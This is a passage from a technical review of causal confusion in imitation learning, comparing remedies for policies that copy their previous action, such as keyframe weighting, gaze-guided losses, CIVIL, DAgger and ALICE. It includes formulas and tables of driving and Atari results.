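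The Hopper experiment also tests the mechanism. With the adversary but no information penalty, the embedding and the present action together predicted the previous action no better than the present action alone, so the embedding no longer carried excess information about the previous action. This policy's error on held-out demonstrations was more than ten times that of the policy trained by plain behaviour cloning, but its reward was more than twice as high.

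These policies did not learn from images, and Wen and colleagues admit that the improvement on images was not significant. In a 2021 paper, they tested the adversarial method on camera images of HalfCheetah, using a larger network and new settings. It earned a reward of 270, compared with 615 for plain behaviour cloning. Chuang and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of adversarial training on large, complex inputs.

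### Using the moments when the action changes

Keyframe weighting, the method in Wen and colleagues' 2021 paper, gives more weight to the frames where copying past actions fails, without modifying the policy itself. A small network first learns to predict the expert's action from past actions alone, without images. Its squared error on each frame then sets that frame's weight in the cloning loss. In the brake-light example, tripling the weight of the frames where the driver switches raises the odds of braking for a pedestrian from 0.39 to about 1.2, so the policy brakes. In CARLA, with dense traffic and no speed reading, the share of successful drives rose from 26% to 37%. But when the policy received its speed, the method reached only 43%, the same as a policy given a single image. In one version with very heavy weights, the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane. Wrongly recorded commands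 would also receive high weights, because past actions don't predict them.

Chuang and colleagues change the network instead, in a method called residual action prediction. One part of it, the memory stream, receives the recent images and learns to predict the change in the action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁. While the driver holds the brake, this change is zero, so storing the last command is of little use. The other part sees only the present image and the memory stream's features, and outputs the action. Its own loss cannot alter the memory stream, which prevents it from pulling the last action back in. Chuang and colleagues justify the target with a lower bound. If m is the memory feature and r the change in the action, then

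$$I(m; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \;\ge\; H(r \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r \mid m)$$

The left side is the information the memory provides about the current action beyond what the previous action already provides. Only the final term depends on the memory stream, so learning to predict the change in action raises the bound.

Chuang and colleagues compared the methods on images. The driving column counts successful drives out of 100 in dense traffic without a speed reading, and the other columns give rewards:

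| Method | CARLA | HalfCheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one image | 13.1 | 4 | 481 |
| Cloning from several images | 34.1 | 615 | 614 |
| Adversary | 31.2 | 270 | 534 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 | 819 | 769 |
| Residual action prediction | 52.0 | 914 | 800 |
| DAgger (asks the expert) | 42.7 | 822 | 699 |

Two offline methods matched or beat DAgger in most of these comparisons, even though DAgger could query the expert, 150,000 times in CARLA. Residual action prediction also did best in a town and in weather that were not in the training data.

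It is less certain why the method works. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory stream to predict the last action itself, which should have encouraged copying, the policy still completed 47 drives. Much of the improvement over 34 drives therefore seems to come from splitting the network into two streams rather than from the choice of target.

### How much of the cue remains

All of these methods may weaken a cue without removing it. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can't guarantee to remove all information about the last action. To measure what was left, they took frames from moving cars and replaced the image history with copies of the present frame, as if the car had been standing still. The plain behaviour-cloning policy then stopped in 41% of cases, the policy with keyframe weighting in 23%, and their own in 16%. Some of these stops could be reasonable, because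 the repeated frames also make the surrounding traffic look stationary. Still, the test intervenes on the input directly, and the remaining 16% suggests that the policy still copies the last action to some extent.

The results on Pong were similar. With the scoreboard visible, OREO raised the score from 3.7 to 12.5, but hiding the scoreboard by hand gave 15.9. When the nuisance variable is known and can be hidden, hiding it works better than OREO.

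Unlike a correct mask, OREO hides the ball in Pong as often as the scoreboard, and a policy can't learn much about returning the ball from frames that don't show it. This harm may outweigh OREO's benefit in Breakout, which also depends on a small ball. OREO scored below plain cloning there in both Park and colleagues' experiments and those of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, with and without the printed digit. Keyframe weighting also does some harm, making the policy slightly worse at predicting the driver's actions on frames where nothing changes.

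The results answer the second objection, that hiding true causes does serious harm, better than the first. Park and colleagues found that OREO lost to plain cloning in only two of 27 games. On the eight games where they varied the drop probability, performance improved as they raised it from 0.25 to 0.75. The network apparently still learns to use the ball even when the ball is visible in only some training passes, and at deployment the ball is always visible. Weakening a nuisance cue without removing it may be good enough for a policy that is needed soon, but it is harder to accept in a car, where the remaining errors fall on the frames in which a pedestrian steps out.

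### Tests on newer robot policies

These methods date from 2020 to 2022, and recent tests of related ideas on current robot policies have been discouraging. *BPP* tested a regulariser that seemed ideal for tasks that require memory, such as entering a password by pressing buttons. It trained the image encoder to predict the true state of the task, for instance how many buttons the robot had already pressed, which is a real cause of the expert's next action. Success fell from 55.5% to 19.0%, and the accuracy of the predicted state fell from 86% to 18% during the policy's own attempts. Learning to extract the task state from the expert's recordings did not ensure that the encoder could extract it in situations the policy itself produced.

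*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) tested generic regularisation on π0.5, a vision-language-action model that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. A real robot had to put a named object into a named container in 50 different layouts. It succeeded in 42% of them with ordinary training and 44% with regularisation (added noise, cropping and dropout), a difference well within the margin of error. With regularisation, an irrelevant object near the wrist camera diverted the robot in 60% of trials instead of 68%. Removing the wrist camera cut this to 12%, but success dropped to 26% because the camera also provided information the robot needed.

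Regularisation did not reduce another failure. When the gripper closed on empty air, the robot still lifted its arm in 82% of trials, with or without noise and dropout. Liu and colleagues point out that in successful demonstrations the robot always lifts its arm after closing the gripper. The brake-light example contained a few frames in which the brake light did not match the situation on the road, and keyframe weighting could amplify them. The grasping demonstrations contain no such frames, and hiding other inputs can't teach the policy what to do after a missed grasp. Adding relabelled recordings of random and failed movements to the training data reduced the failure rate to 44%.

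## Asking the demonstrator what mattered

If a bowl stands beside the cup in every demonstration, no change to the training loss can show which of the two the operator was reaching for. The operator does know, so several groups collect extra information along with the images and actions. They ask people to mark or name the objects that matter, or use an eye tracker to record where people look.

### Why the recordings leave the policy underdetermined

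Dai and colleagues make the case for this with linear regression. Let c and b be the positions of the cup and the bowl along the table, each measured in centimetres from its own average over the demonstrations. The policy moves the gripper to

$$u = w_1 c + w_2 b$$

The operator's rule has the weights (1, 0). If the bowl keeps a fixed distance from the cup, c and b are always equal, so, as with the cup and the mat, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the demonstrations exactly. In general, the learned weights are

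$$\hat{W} = W^* + V$$

where W* is the operator's rule and V is any set of weights that gives zero on every demonstration, here any multiple of (−1, 1).

Suppose the demonstrations have the cup at −15, 0 and 15. The four rules below all fit them perfectly, but they give different commands in a new scene with the cup at −15 and the bowl at 15:

| Weight on cup | Weight on bowl | Error on demonstrations | Gripper moves to | Distance from cup |
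|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −15 | 0 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 15 cm |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 30 cm |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −75 | 60 cm |

The standard least-squares formula chooses the smallest weights that fit, which are 0.5 and 0.5. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't change that.

This result strictly holds only when one input is an exact linear function of the others, although Dai and colleagues state it for any correlation between the inputs. If the bowl's distance from the cup varies at all, noise-free demonstrations determine the weights. Real demonstrations contain noise, which leaves some error in the weights. With 20 demonstrations, if that distance varies by about 1 cm and the operator's commands are also off by about 1 cm, the weight on the bowl will typically be wrong by about 0.22. The gripper would then miss the cup by about 7 cm in the new scene, and halving this error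 would take four times as many demonstrations.

### Markers and spoken descriptions

CIVIL, a method from Dai and colleagues, collects two extra signals. Before a demonstration, the operator sticks small printed cubes to the objects that matter, and the camera measures the cubes' positions. While steering the arm, the operator also names relevant objects aloud, such as a light on the coffee machine. A video segmentation model finds the named and marked objects, and the software blacks out everything outside their bounding boxes.

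Training then has two phases. In the first, an encoder turns the masked images into a short list of features. Some of these features have to match the measured positions of the cubes, so the cup's position gets coordinates of its own without any need for an unsupervised encoder to discover it. The remaining features have no labels and can capture whatever else in the masked image helps to predict the actions, such as the colour of the light. In the second phase, the first encoder f stays fixed while a new encoder h learns to produce the same features from the complete image x:

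$$L = \sum \lVert f(x_{\text{masked}}) - h(x) \rVert^2$$

The software also paints the cubes out of the recorded images. At deployment, the policy therefore needs no cubes, speech or segmentation model.

The second phase could bring the original problem back. The new encoder takes the whole image as input, and if the bowl always stands beside the cup, it can predict the cup's position from the bowl. Dai and colleagues expect the new encoder to use the same regions of the image as the first, but the loss doesn't require this. Their optional "play data" can help. To collect it, someone rearranges the objects and records images, marker positions and descriptions, without having to demonstrate the task again.

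In a simulated picking task, a red block started on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations, but could be anywhere in the tests. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL picked up the block from the middle of the table almost every time, while plain cloning and the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. This is weak evidence about causal confusion, because the irrelevant objects lay in random positions throughout. CIVIL also had play data from randomly arranged scenes, which would have helped it locate the block in new places.

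The demonstrations on a real robot arm did include misleading correlations. In one task, a tomato can was present whenever the robot had to stir vegetables, and a sauce bottle whenever it had to scoop meat. In another, a bowl always stood in front of the cup. The researchers then broke these correlations in the tests. After 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, CIVIL did significantly better than two alternatives in all four tasks.

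One of those alternatives also used a person's choice of relevant objects, yet it succeeded less than 15% of the time. Dai and colleagues suggest two reasons: the policy also received features from the whole image, so it could still use the irrelevant objects, and the object detector failed at deployment, especially when the gripper touched something. If they are right, identifying the relevant objects isn't enough when the policy still receives the others as input.

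Marking and naming objects takes time that the demonstrator could spend on more demonstrations. To measure this trade-off, Dai and colleagues gave ten people five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with these extra signals and once without. People gave about nine demonstrations with the signals and eleven without. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes of the pooled data. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests and plain behaviour cloning in about 40%.

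Causal confusion probably doesn't explain all of this difference. The cup always started in the same place, yet the cloned policy failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to the marker readings, which teach the encoder to measure positions precisely. Eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before, so they may have been unusually good at choosing where to put the markers.

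### Training on where people look

Gaze requires less of the demonstrator, because people look at things anyway. GABRIL, the method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, turns the recorded gaze into a map of each image and trains the network to be most active in the same places. The map for frame i combines the gaze points (x, y) from that frame and from the k frames before and after it:

$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\, \mathcal{N}\big((x_{i+j}, y_{i+j}),\; \gamma^2 \beta^{-2|j|} I\big)$$

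Each gaze point adds a round blob about γ wide to the map. With α at 0.7, as in the Atari experiments, a point three frames away counts about a third as much as the present one, and β makes its blob slightly wider. Past frames are included because people remember what they have just seen, and future frames because people often look at an object before it becomes important. The software then rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, giving gᵢ.

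To obtain a comparable map from the network, GABRIL takes the last convolutional layer, averages the absolute activations at each location, normalises them and enlarges the result to the size of the image. If φ(ψ(oᵢ)) is this map for image oᵢ, the loss is

$$L = L_{BC} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_i \lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \rVert^2$$

where L_BC is the ordinary cloning loss, N the number of images and M the number of pixels in each map. The policy doesn't need gaze at deployment.

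Banayeeanzade and colleagues support this with a short proof, which assumes that changing a nuisance variable doesn't change where the expert looks. If the gaze map also fully determined the network's features, the policy's actions would depend only on the gaze map, so changing a nuisance variable couldn't affect them. But such features would be nearly useless, because a gaze map shows that the driver looked at the traffic light but not whether it was red. Banayeeanzade and colleagues accept that a good policy needs more than the gaze map contains, so the proof motivates the loss but doesn't guarantee that it works.

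They tested the method on 15 Atari games, for which they had recorded over 19 hours of human play. The table shows the average improvement over plain cloning, with and without the previous action printed on the screen. Gaze-modulated dropout, an earlier method, hides features more often the further they are from the player's gaze.

| Method | Ordinary screen, mean | With printed action, mean | With printed action, median |
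|---|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 7.0% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% | 15.8% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 21.5% |
| OREO and GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% | 25.4% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout and GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% | 27.0% |

On the ordinary screen, OREO's random hiding of objects and GABRIL's use of gaze helped equally, and together they helped more than either alone. With the action printed on the screen, most of the combined gain came from gaze, since adding OREO to GABRIL raised the mean by only about two points.

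Averaged across the individual games, the printed action lowered a cloned policy's score by about 30% and GABRIL's by about 22%. Gaze therefore made the policy less sensitive to this nuisance variable, but most of the loss remained.

The researchers recorded 200 driving demonstrations, with gaze data, in the CARLA simulator. GABRIL raised the driving score by 8.2 points on familiar routes and 8.5 on unfamiliar ones. The score is a percentage that combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other faults.

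### The 571% improvement

A much larger figure for gaze comes from Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*. Their loss compares a gaze map g with the network's activation map f, after normalising f to add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i,j} g_{ij} \log \frac{g_{ij} + \epsilon}{f_{ij} + \epsilon}$$

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. The loss is high when the network has little activity where the person looked. Saran and colleagues intended it not to penalise activity in other regions, because a player may also use things outside the centre of gaze. But because of the normalisation, activity elsewhere also raises the loss by leaving less for the places where the person looked.

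Researchers printed past actions on the frames of 20 Atari games and trained policies on 15 minutes of human play per game. Policies trained with the gaze loss scored 571% higher than plain cloning on the same altered frames. This figure is the mean of the percentage improvements in 19 games. It excludes Breakout, where the cloned policy scored zero and a percentage improvement is therefore undefined.

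One game, Hero, accounts for most of the mean improvement. Printing the actions reduced the cloned policy's score in Hero from 13,255 to 110, while the policy with the gaze loss still scored 10,038, an improvement of 9,051%. Without Hero, the mean is about 100%, and the median over the 19 games is 49%. Saran and colleagues also give a more informative comparison, the average drop in score caused by the printed actions, which was 48% with plain cloning and 34% with the gaze loss.

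The same loss improved on cloning by only 0.8% when Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried it on their own recordings with the printed action. Nobody has established why, but one possible reason is that the game in the older recordings paused at every frame until the player acted, so players had time to look at everything relevant. In the newer recordings, the game ran at 10 to 20 frames per second.

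### Causes that the extra signals miss

Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that nuisance variables can distract even an expert, which would break the assumption behind their proof. They discarded every episode in which the player was distracted or played badly, so their results don't show what happens with careless gaze data.

People also respond to things they aren't looking at. A driver can notice a cyclist at the edge of vision, or remember a car that has moved out of sight. Saran and colleagues therefore treat a person's gaze as sufficient but not necessary evidence that something matters. They found that a strong program trained by reinforcement learning to play Breakout attended to more of the screen than the gaze map covered.

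A gaze map is even less useful for stopping a policy from copying its previous action when the policy receives several frames. A driver should look at the road ahead, but changes in the road's appearance between frames also reveal the car's last movement. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that they didn't design GABRIL for the copycat problem.

Eye tracking can be difficult outside a laboratory, but remote control makes it easier because the operator already watches a screen or wears a headset. *GazeAct* (2026) records gaze on the robot's camera feed and transfers each gaze point to the robot's other cameras. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) uses a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. Both use the gaze recordings to train vision-language-action models that don't need an eye tracker at deployment.

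Explicit descriptions have a different weakness. Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one. Because CIVIL blacks out everything people don't mention, a forgotten object disappears from the training images.

A robot could instead ask about features that the person may have neglected. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and carries it past a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations alone can't show whether the person doesn't care how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too focused on keeping it upright to control the distance. Their program looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person what they are and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead has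 people compare two movements, because someone who struggled to attend to a feature may struggle again in a new demonstration.

These methods learn what the person values instead of cloning actions, and they are better at finding neglected causes than at finding nuisance variables. If the bowl always stands beside the cup, the bowl's distance from the gripper hardly varies at the moment of grasping, so the bowl would look like something the person cared about. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes causes from nuisance variables more directly. The person moves one object while the robot's motion stays the same, so only that object can explain a change in the person's feedback.

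### How well imperfect signals work

The extra signal doesn't have to cover every frame. In two Atari games, Demon Attack and Seaquest, GABRIL worked reasonably well when only 20% of the data included gaze. On Dai and colleagues' real robot, CIVIL did better than the alternatives even though the camera detected the markers in only some frames.

Some of the benefit may not depend on the person. Saran and colleagues replaced the gaze map with a map of what was moving on the screen, in an imitation method that infers the expert's actions from the images. With 15 minutes of play per game, the motion map improved scores by an average of 134%, compared with 161% for gaze. With 300 minutes, the improvements were 213% for motion and 344% for gaze, although one game, Centipede, contributed heavily to the gaze result.

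Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, in *AutoFocus-IL*, replaced the demonstrator's gaze with the judgement of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The model receives a sample of frames from a demonstration, infers the task, and picks out the objects that matter for the driver's action. These are average driving scores on GABRIL's driving data, with icons added to the screen to show the previous action:

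| Method | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| GABRIL, with human gaze | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| AutoFocus-IL, no human gaze | 44.7 | 26.8 |

Each score comes from only 20 drives, so the four-point difference on familiar routes could easily be chance. The result still suggests that the missing information need not come from the demonstrator when the task is as widely understood as driving. A model would have more trouble with a personal preference, such as a user's wish that the robot handle only blue cups.

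The quality of the map mattered a lot. When Gong and colleagues built it from the current frame alone, without the objects' recent positions, the scores fell to 34.9 and 12.6, below GABRIL's. Applying the map to more training frames also helped, up to about 75% of them. The model selects the important objects only when something enters or leaves the view, so it can leave out a pedestrian who was already visible and then steps into the road.

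## The view that the problem is covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that cloned policies repeat their own last action because of ordinary covariate shift, and that the remedy is to train the policy for the situations its own actions lead to. They think that masks, markers and eye trackers, which all help the policy find the parts of the image that matter, address the wrong problem.

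### The case against a causal diagnosis

De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder of the present state and the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues object that the learner can see this supposed confounder. By the standard definition, a state s and an action a are confounded only if

$$p(a \mid do(s)) \neq p(a \mid s)$$

Proponents of this view found no hidden variable in the published tests they examined that could make the expert and the cloned policy differ. Without such a variable, plain cloning would recover the expert's rule, given unlimited data covering every state and a network flexible enough to represent the rule.

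Real learners have too little data, a network that can't quite express what the expert does, or both, so some error always remains. A feature such as the last action concentrates that error on the few frames where the action changes, and feedback then makes that error worse.

Spencer and colleagues also point out that engineers noticed this problem long before anyone explained it in causal terms. Dean Pomerleau described the feedback problem in 1989, and a 2006 project on off-road driving reported that its policy had learned to rely on past steering commands. A policy also often needs information about its past actions to move smoothly, so removing all trace of them can make its movement jerky.

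### Three regimes

The damage from the remaining error depends on whether the network can express the expert's rule and on how well the demonstrations cover the states the policy will visit. The density ratio C measures this coverage as the largest factor by which the policy visits any state more often than the expert did.

Let T be the number of steps, ε the policy's error rate, and u the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Each step costs at most 1. The table gives upper bounds on the extra cost compared with the expert, and their values for T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 5:

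| Regime | Network can express the expert | Density ratio | Bound for cloning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any | 0, because ε can reach 0 | 0 |
| "Goldilocks" | No | At most C | TCuε | 5 |
| Hard | No | Unbounded | T²ε | 100 |

In the hard case, the policy leaves the expert's path with probability ε at each of T steps, and each departure can cause errors on up to T steps, so the bound on total cost is T²ε. With these numbers, the bound equals the highest possible cost, so it is uninformative. In the Goldilocks regime, an error rate of ε on the expert's states can grow to at most Cε on the policy's own states, and each error adds at most u to the total cost. If C were 100 instead of 5, this bound would be no better than the hard-case bound.

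Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks belong in the Goldilocks regime. The task with the red mat does not, because the mat lies under the cup in every demonstration. If a slightly clumsy policy separates the two, it reaches states that never appear in the demonstrations, and the density ratio is infinite.

### DAgger and ALICE

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses the mismatch directly. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell, who is also one of Spencer's co-authors, introduced it in 2011. The policy first learns from the demonstrations and then acts on its own. The expert labels the states the policy reaches with the correct actions, and the policy trains again on the old and new data together. After a few rounds, the data include the cup beside the mat and the pedestrian ahead with the brake light off, each labelled with the expert's action.

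This reduces the bound to uTε, which is 1 with the numbers above. The comparison slightly favours DAgger, because its ε is the error on the policy's own states, which may be harder than the expert's. In the brake-light example, the copycat has an error rate of 2% on the recordings, while a policy that follows its visual cue has 5%. On the road, the second policy's error rate stays at about 5%, but a copycat that never brakes is wrong half of the time.

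DAgger also can't undo permanent mistakes. Its bound is proportional to u, which is 10 if the expert needs 10 steps to get back on course. If a mistake is permanent, u can be as large as T, and DAgger then has no better guarantee than cloning.

Engineers still use this approach, although the main practical difficulty is that the expert has to give quick, precise commands while another policy is moving the machine. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) estimates a robot policy's errors and adds matching noise to the expert's corrections to create more examples of recovery. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents built on language models.

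Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE, which needs a simulator but no further answers from the expert. The current policy runs in the simulator to find out which states it visits. In the simplest version, each recorded frame then receives a weight equal to the density ratio for its state:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_E(s)}\;\ell\big(\pi(s), a\big)\right]$$

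Here ρ_π(s) is how often the policy visits state s, ρ_E(s) is how often the expert visited it, and ℓ is the ordinary cloning loss. Retraining changes the policy, which changes the weights, so the procedure repeats and pools the losses from all rounds. If the estimated ratios are off by γ on average, the bound is Tu(ε + γ). With γ = 0.01, the bound is 2.

The brake-light example suggests that this could work without anyone identifying the light as a nuisance variable. A pedestrian is in view with the light off in only 1% of the recorded frames. A copycat car that starts out driving never brakes, so it meets this combination in half of its frames, and these frames receive a weight of 50. The odds of braking rise from 0.39 to 19, which is exactly what the visual cue supports on its own. Once the policy follows the cue, the weight falls to about 3.4, but the odds still favour braking by about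 1.4 to 1, so the policy doesn't go back to copying.

The calculation was easy because the scene had only two yes-or-no variables. The ratio is much harder to estimate for camera images, and Spencer and colleagues suggest shrinking the estimated weights to limit extreme values. Weighting also cannot help with a situation that no recorded frame shows. Another ALICE loss avoids the ratio by matching the states that follow the policy's actions to those the expert reached. It requires that the policy can always return to the expert's states in one step, which Spencer and colleagues admit is often a very strong condition.

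### What the benchmarks found

Spencer and colleagues trained plain cloned policies on common simulated control tasks, with 25 demonstrations for each. They also tried adding the previous action to the input, much as de Haan and colleagues had done. These are average rewards:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning with the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
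| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 | 4388 | 4338 |
| Ant | 4186 | 3353 | 2919 |
| Walker2d | 5496 | 5349 | 4451 |

Cloning nearly matched the expert in most tasks, and including the previous action in the input usually made little difference. Including it did no harm in MountainCar, one of the tasks that de Haan and colleagues used to demonstrate causal confusion. Spencer and colleagues report that where other papers found that cloning performed poorly, it gave reasonable results when they repeated the experiments with stronger optimisation and different networks. They conclude that these benchmarks belong in the easy regime and are too simple to show the failures that engineers see on real machines.

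This is good evidence that poor training exaggerated some earlier results, but weaker evidence against causal confusion in general. Reward fell by 17% in Walker2d and 13% in Ant when the policy could see the previous action, although both drops are smaller than the spread of the results. None of the tasks used images, so the results can't explain the effect of Pong's scoreboard. The paper also contains no results for ALICE, its method for the Goldilocks regime, because cloning left so little room for improvement, so only the theorems support it.

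Spencer and colleagues also cite the version of Wen and colleagues' 2020 method that has an information penalty but no adversary. They argue that a better network was enough to make cloning competitive with DAgger in many tasks. That was true in HalfCheetah, but in Hopper the full method, which specifically targeted the previous action, earned more than twice the reward of the penalty alone.

### Same behaviour, different remedies

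De Haan and colleagues accept that covariate shift is involved, and they introduce causal misidentification as one of its effects. Much of the dispute over the word "confounder" arises because Spencer and colleagues ask about the complete state, while de Haan and colleagues ask about single factors such as the mat's position.

In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the true causes were always visible, yet a policy trained on a finite dataset could still rely on the nuisance variable. Knowing that cloning would work with unlimited data doesn't much help an engineer with 200 demonstrations decide whether to record more, query the expert or hide part of the image.

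The strongest evidence for the covariate-shift view comes from de Haan and colleagues' own tests of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, a second network learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy learns by trial and error to avoid detection. A copycat car would be easy to detect because it drives on when a pedestrian is ahead, which the expert never does. GAIL's learning curves with and without the added previous action did not differ significantly. The policy trained on the consequences of its own actions, without a mask or a causal graph.

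However, GAIL used about 1,500 episodes on Hopper, far more than the search over masks needed, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games. DAgger also worked eventually, but it needed hundreds of expert answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match a policy trained without the nuisance variable. Both results support the diagnosis of Spencer and colleagues, but the number of episodes and expert answers involved is a good reason to look for the nuisance variable anyway.

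Acting during training also protects a policy only against shifts that occur during training. The bounds above compare the policy and the expert in the same environment, and say nothing about a new owner who moves the mat. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested such a change with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knew which way the robot was facing. The learner instead received a compass reading that a hidden wind disturbed, and the wind's pattern changed after training. The table shows success rates in the smaller of two mazes as the disturbance to the compass grew:

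| Strength of disturbance | Cloning | GAIL | Cloning without the compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 47.7% | 80.5% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 30.6% | 40.0% | 81.1% |
| 85% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 81.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |

Learning by acting helped as much as removing the compass when the disturbance was weak, but only removing the compass kept working as the disturbance grew. Policies with and without the compass had earned similar returns during training, before the wind changed, so more practice in the same wind would not have revealed the problem. The comparison strongly favours the causal method, because Tagor and colleagues supplied the causal graph that identified the compass as the input to drop.

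### When the confounder is hidden

Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden confounder would make cloning fail even with unlimited data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study when the learner can solve this problem by acting. In their setting, a hidden context is drawn at the start of each episode and stays fixed. The expert sees the context, but the learner has to infer it from the history of states and actions.

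Their simplest example has five levers, one of which is correct in each episode. Each pull gives positive or negative feedback. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. The learner starts with no information about which lever is correct, so it pulls one at random and gets negative feedback.

How likely is this lever to be the correct one? In the demonstrations, a pull was strong evidence, because the expert knew the answer. A cloned policy treats its own pull in the same way and puts the probability at

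$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 4 \times 0.025 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

where 0.025 is how often the expert pulls any particular wrong lever. The policy therefore pulls the lever again, and a second negative result raises its confidence to 98%. The learner's pull was really an intervention and carried no information about the context. Leaving out the factors of 0.9 and 0.025 gives a probability of about 10% after the first pull and 4% after the second, so the learner moves on to another lever.

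With feedback that is right 99% of the time, even the mistaken calculation gives only 8%, and the cloned policy stops repeating its first choice. This may explain why Swamy and colleagues found sharp boundaries after 2,000 pulls, where small changes in the error rates decided whether the offline learner matched the expert or kept repeating its first random choice. The learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

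Their general theorem concerns the average shortfall from the expert per step as episodes become very long. It has three main conditions:

- The history must eventually reveal enough about the context to judge actions nearly as well as someone who can see it.
- The class of policies must contain one whose imitation errors tend to zero as the episode continues.
- For methods like DAgger, the expert must be able to recover from any mistake at a limited cost, H.

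If training comes within ε of the best solution to the matching problem, the shortfall is at most ε for methods like GAIL and Hε for methods like DAgger. These bounds exclude early mistakes because the learner has time to recover from them. The bound for cloning sums the errors over the whole episode, including any made before the learner could have known the context.

Swamy and colleagues describe online interaction as "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent compounding errors and latching. The theorem establishes sufficiency under these conditions. Necessity holds only in the worst case, and the example they use to prove it has no hidden context. In that example, a walker on a cliff steps off with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The error rate tends to zero, but the chance of still being at the top after t steps is also 1/(t + 1), so nearly every long walk ends at the bottom. Some offline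 learners do succeed, including many in the lever experiments, but they have no guarantee of success. Swamy and colleagues criticise the offline copycat remedies from Wen and Chuang's groups for lacking this guarantee.

They also tested HalfCheetah with a hidden target speed, where the learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the cloned policy a five-step history lowered its reward, while DAgger showed no sharp decline. Besides acting in the environment, DAgger received expert labels for 180 runs beyond the 25 demonstrations. The extra labels could explain part of its lead over cloning, but they don't explain why history made the cloned policy worse.

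### Staying offline with a hidden confounder

Offline methods have to replace interaction with assumptions about the hidden variable. Bo and Ghassami consider a driver who adjusts to the grip of the road, which the learner can't measure. They assume that two recorded quantities, the previous state and a noisy reading such as wheel slip, each carry enough information about the grip. They also assume that every state is possible at every level of grip, and that the previous state doesn't influence the driver's action in any other way. The learner can then calculate how the driver would respond if someone set the present state. But the resulting policy ignores the current grip and chooses the action the driver would take most often across all road conditions. It is robust to a recalibrated sensor, but it can't slow down specifically for ice.

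Other methods use an instrumental variable, which affects the observed state but has no other connection to the expert's action. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) give a test for finding a valid instrument when a confounder acts over several time steps. Their method can then train the policy offline or with a simulator. An instrument helps when hidden noise has corrupted the expert's actions. When the expert could see the hidden variable, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses the history to infer what the expert knew.

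Tagor and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the causal graph, that each hidden influence lasts only a few steps, and that the same mechanisms operate at every step. Of their four causal methods, only cloning learns without interaction. It succeeded in 77.9% of attempts in the smaller maze (against 87.6% for the expert), 39.8% in the larger one (against 55.9%) and 10.4% with a simulated humanoid (against 33.8%). The expert's successful humanoid runs averaged nearly 1,000 steps. The policy no longer received the misleading input, but in the longer tasks its small errors still accumulated and carried it into states that the demonstrations didn't cover.

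## Whether images can be disentangled well enough, and whether they need to be

Tagor and colleagues could remove the misleading compass because it was a separate input. A brake light is only part of a camera image, so a method that masks nuisance variables needs a representation in which the light has its own coordinate. Researchers disagree about whether an encoder can learn such a representation from images, and about how much worse a policy performs without one.

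### Why images alone don't determine the factors

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that no method can disentangle arbitrary data using only unlabelled images. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that this result holds even with infinite data.

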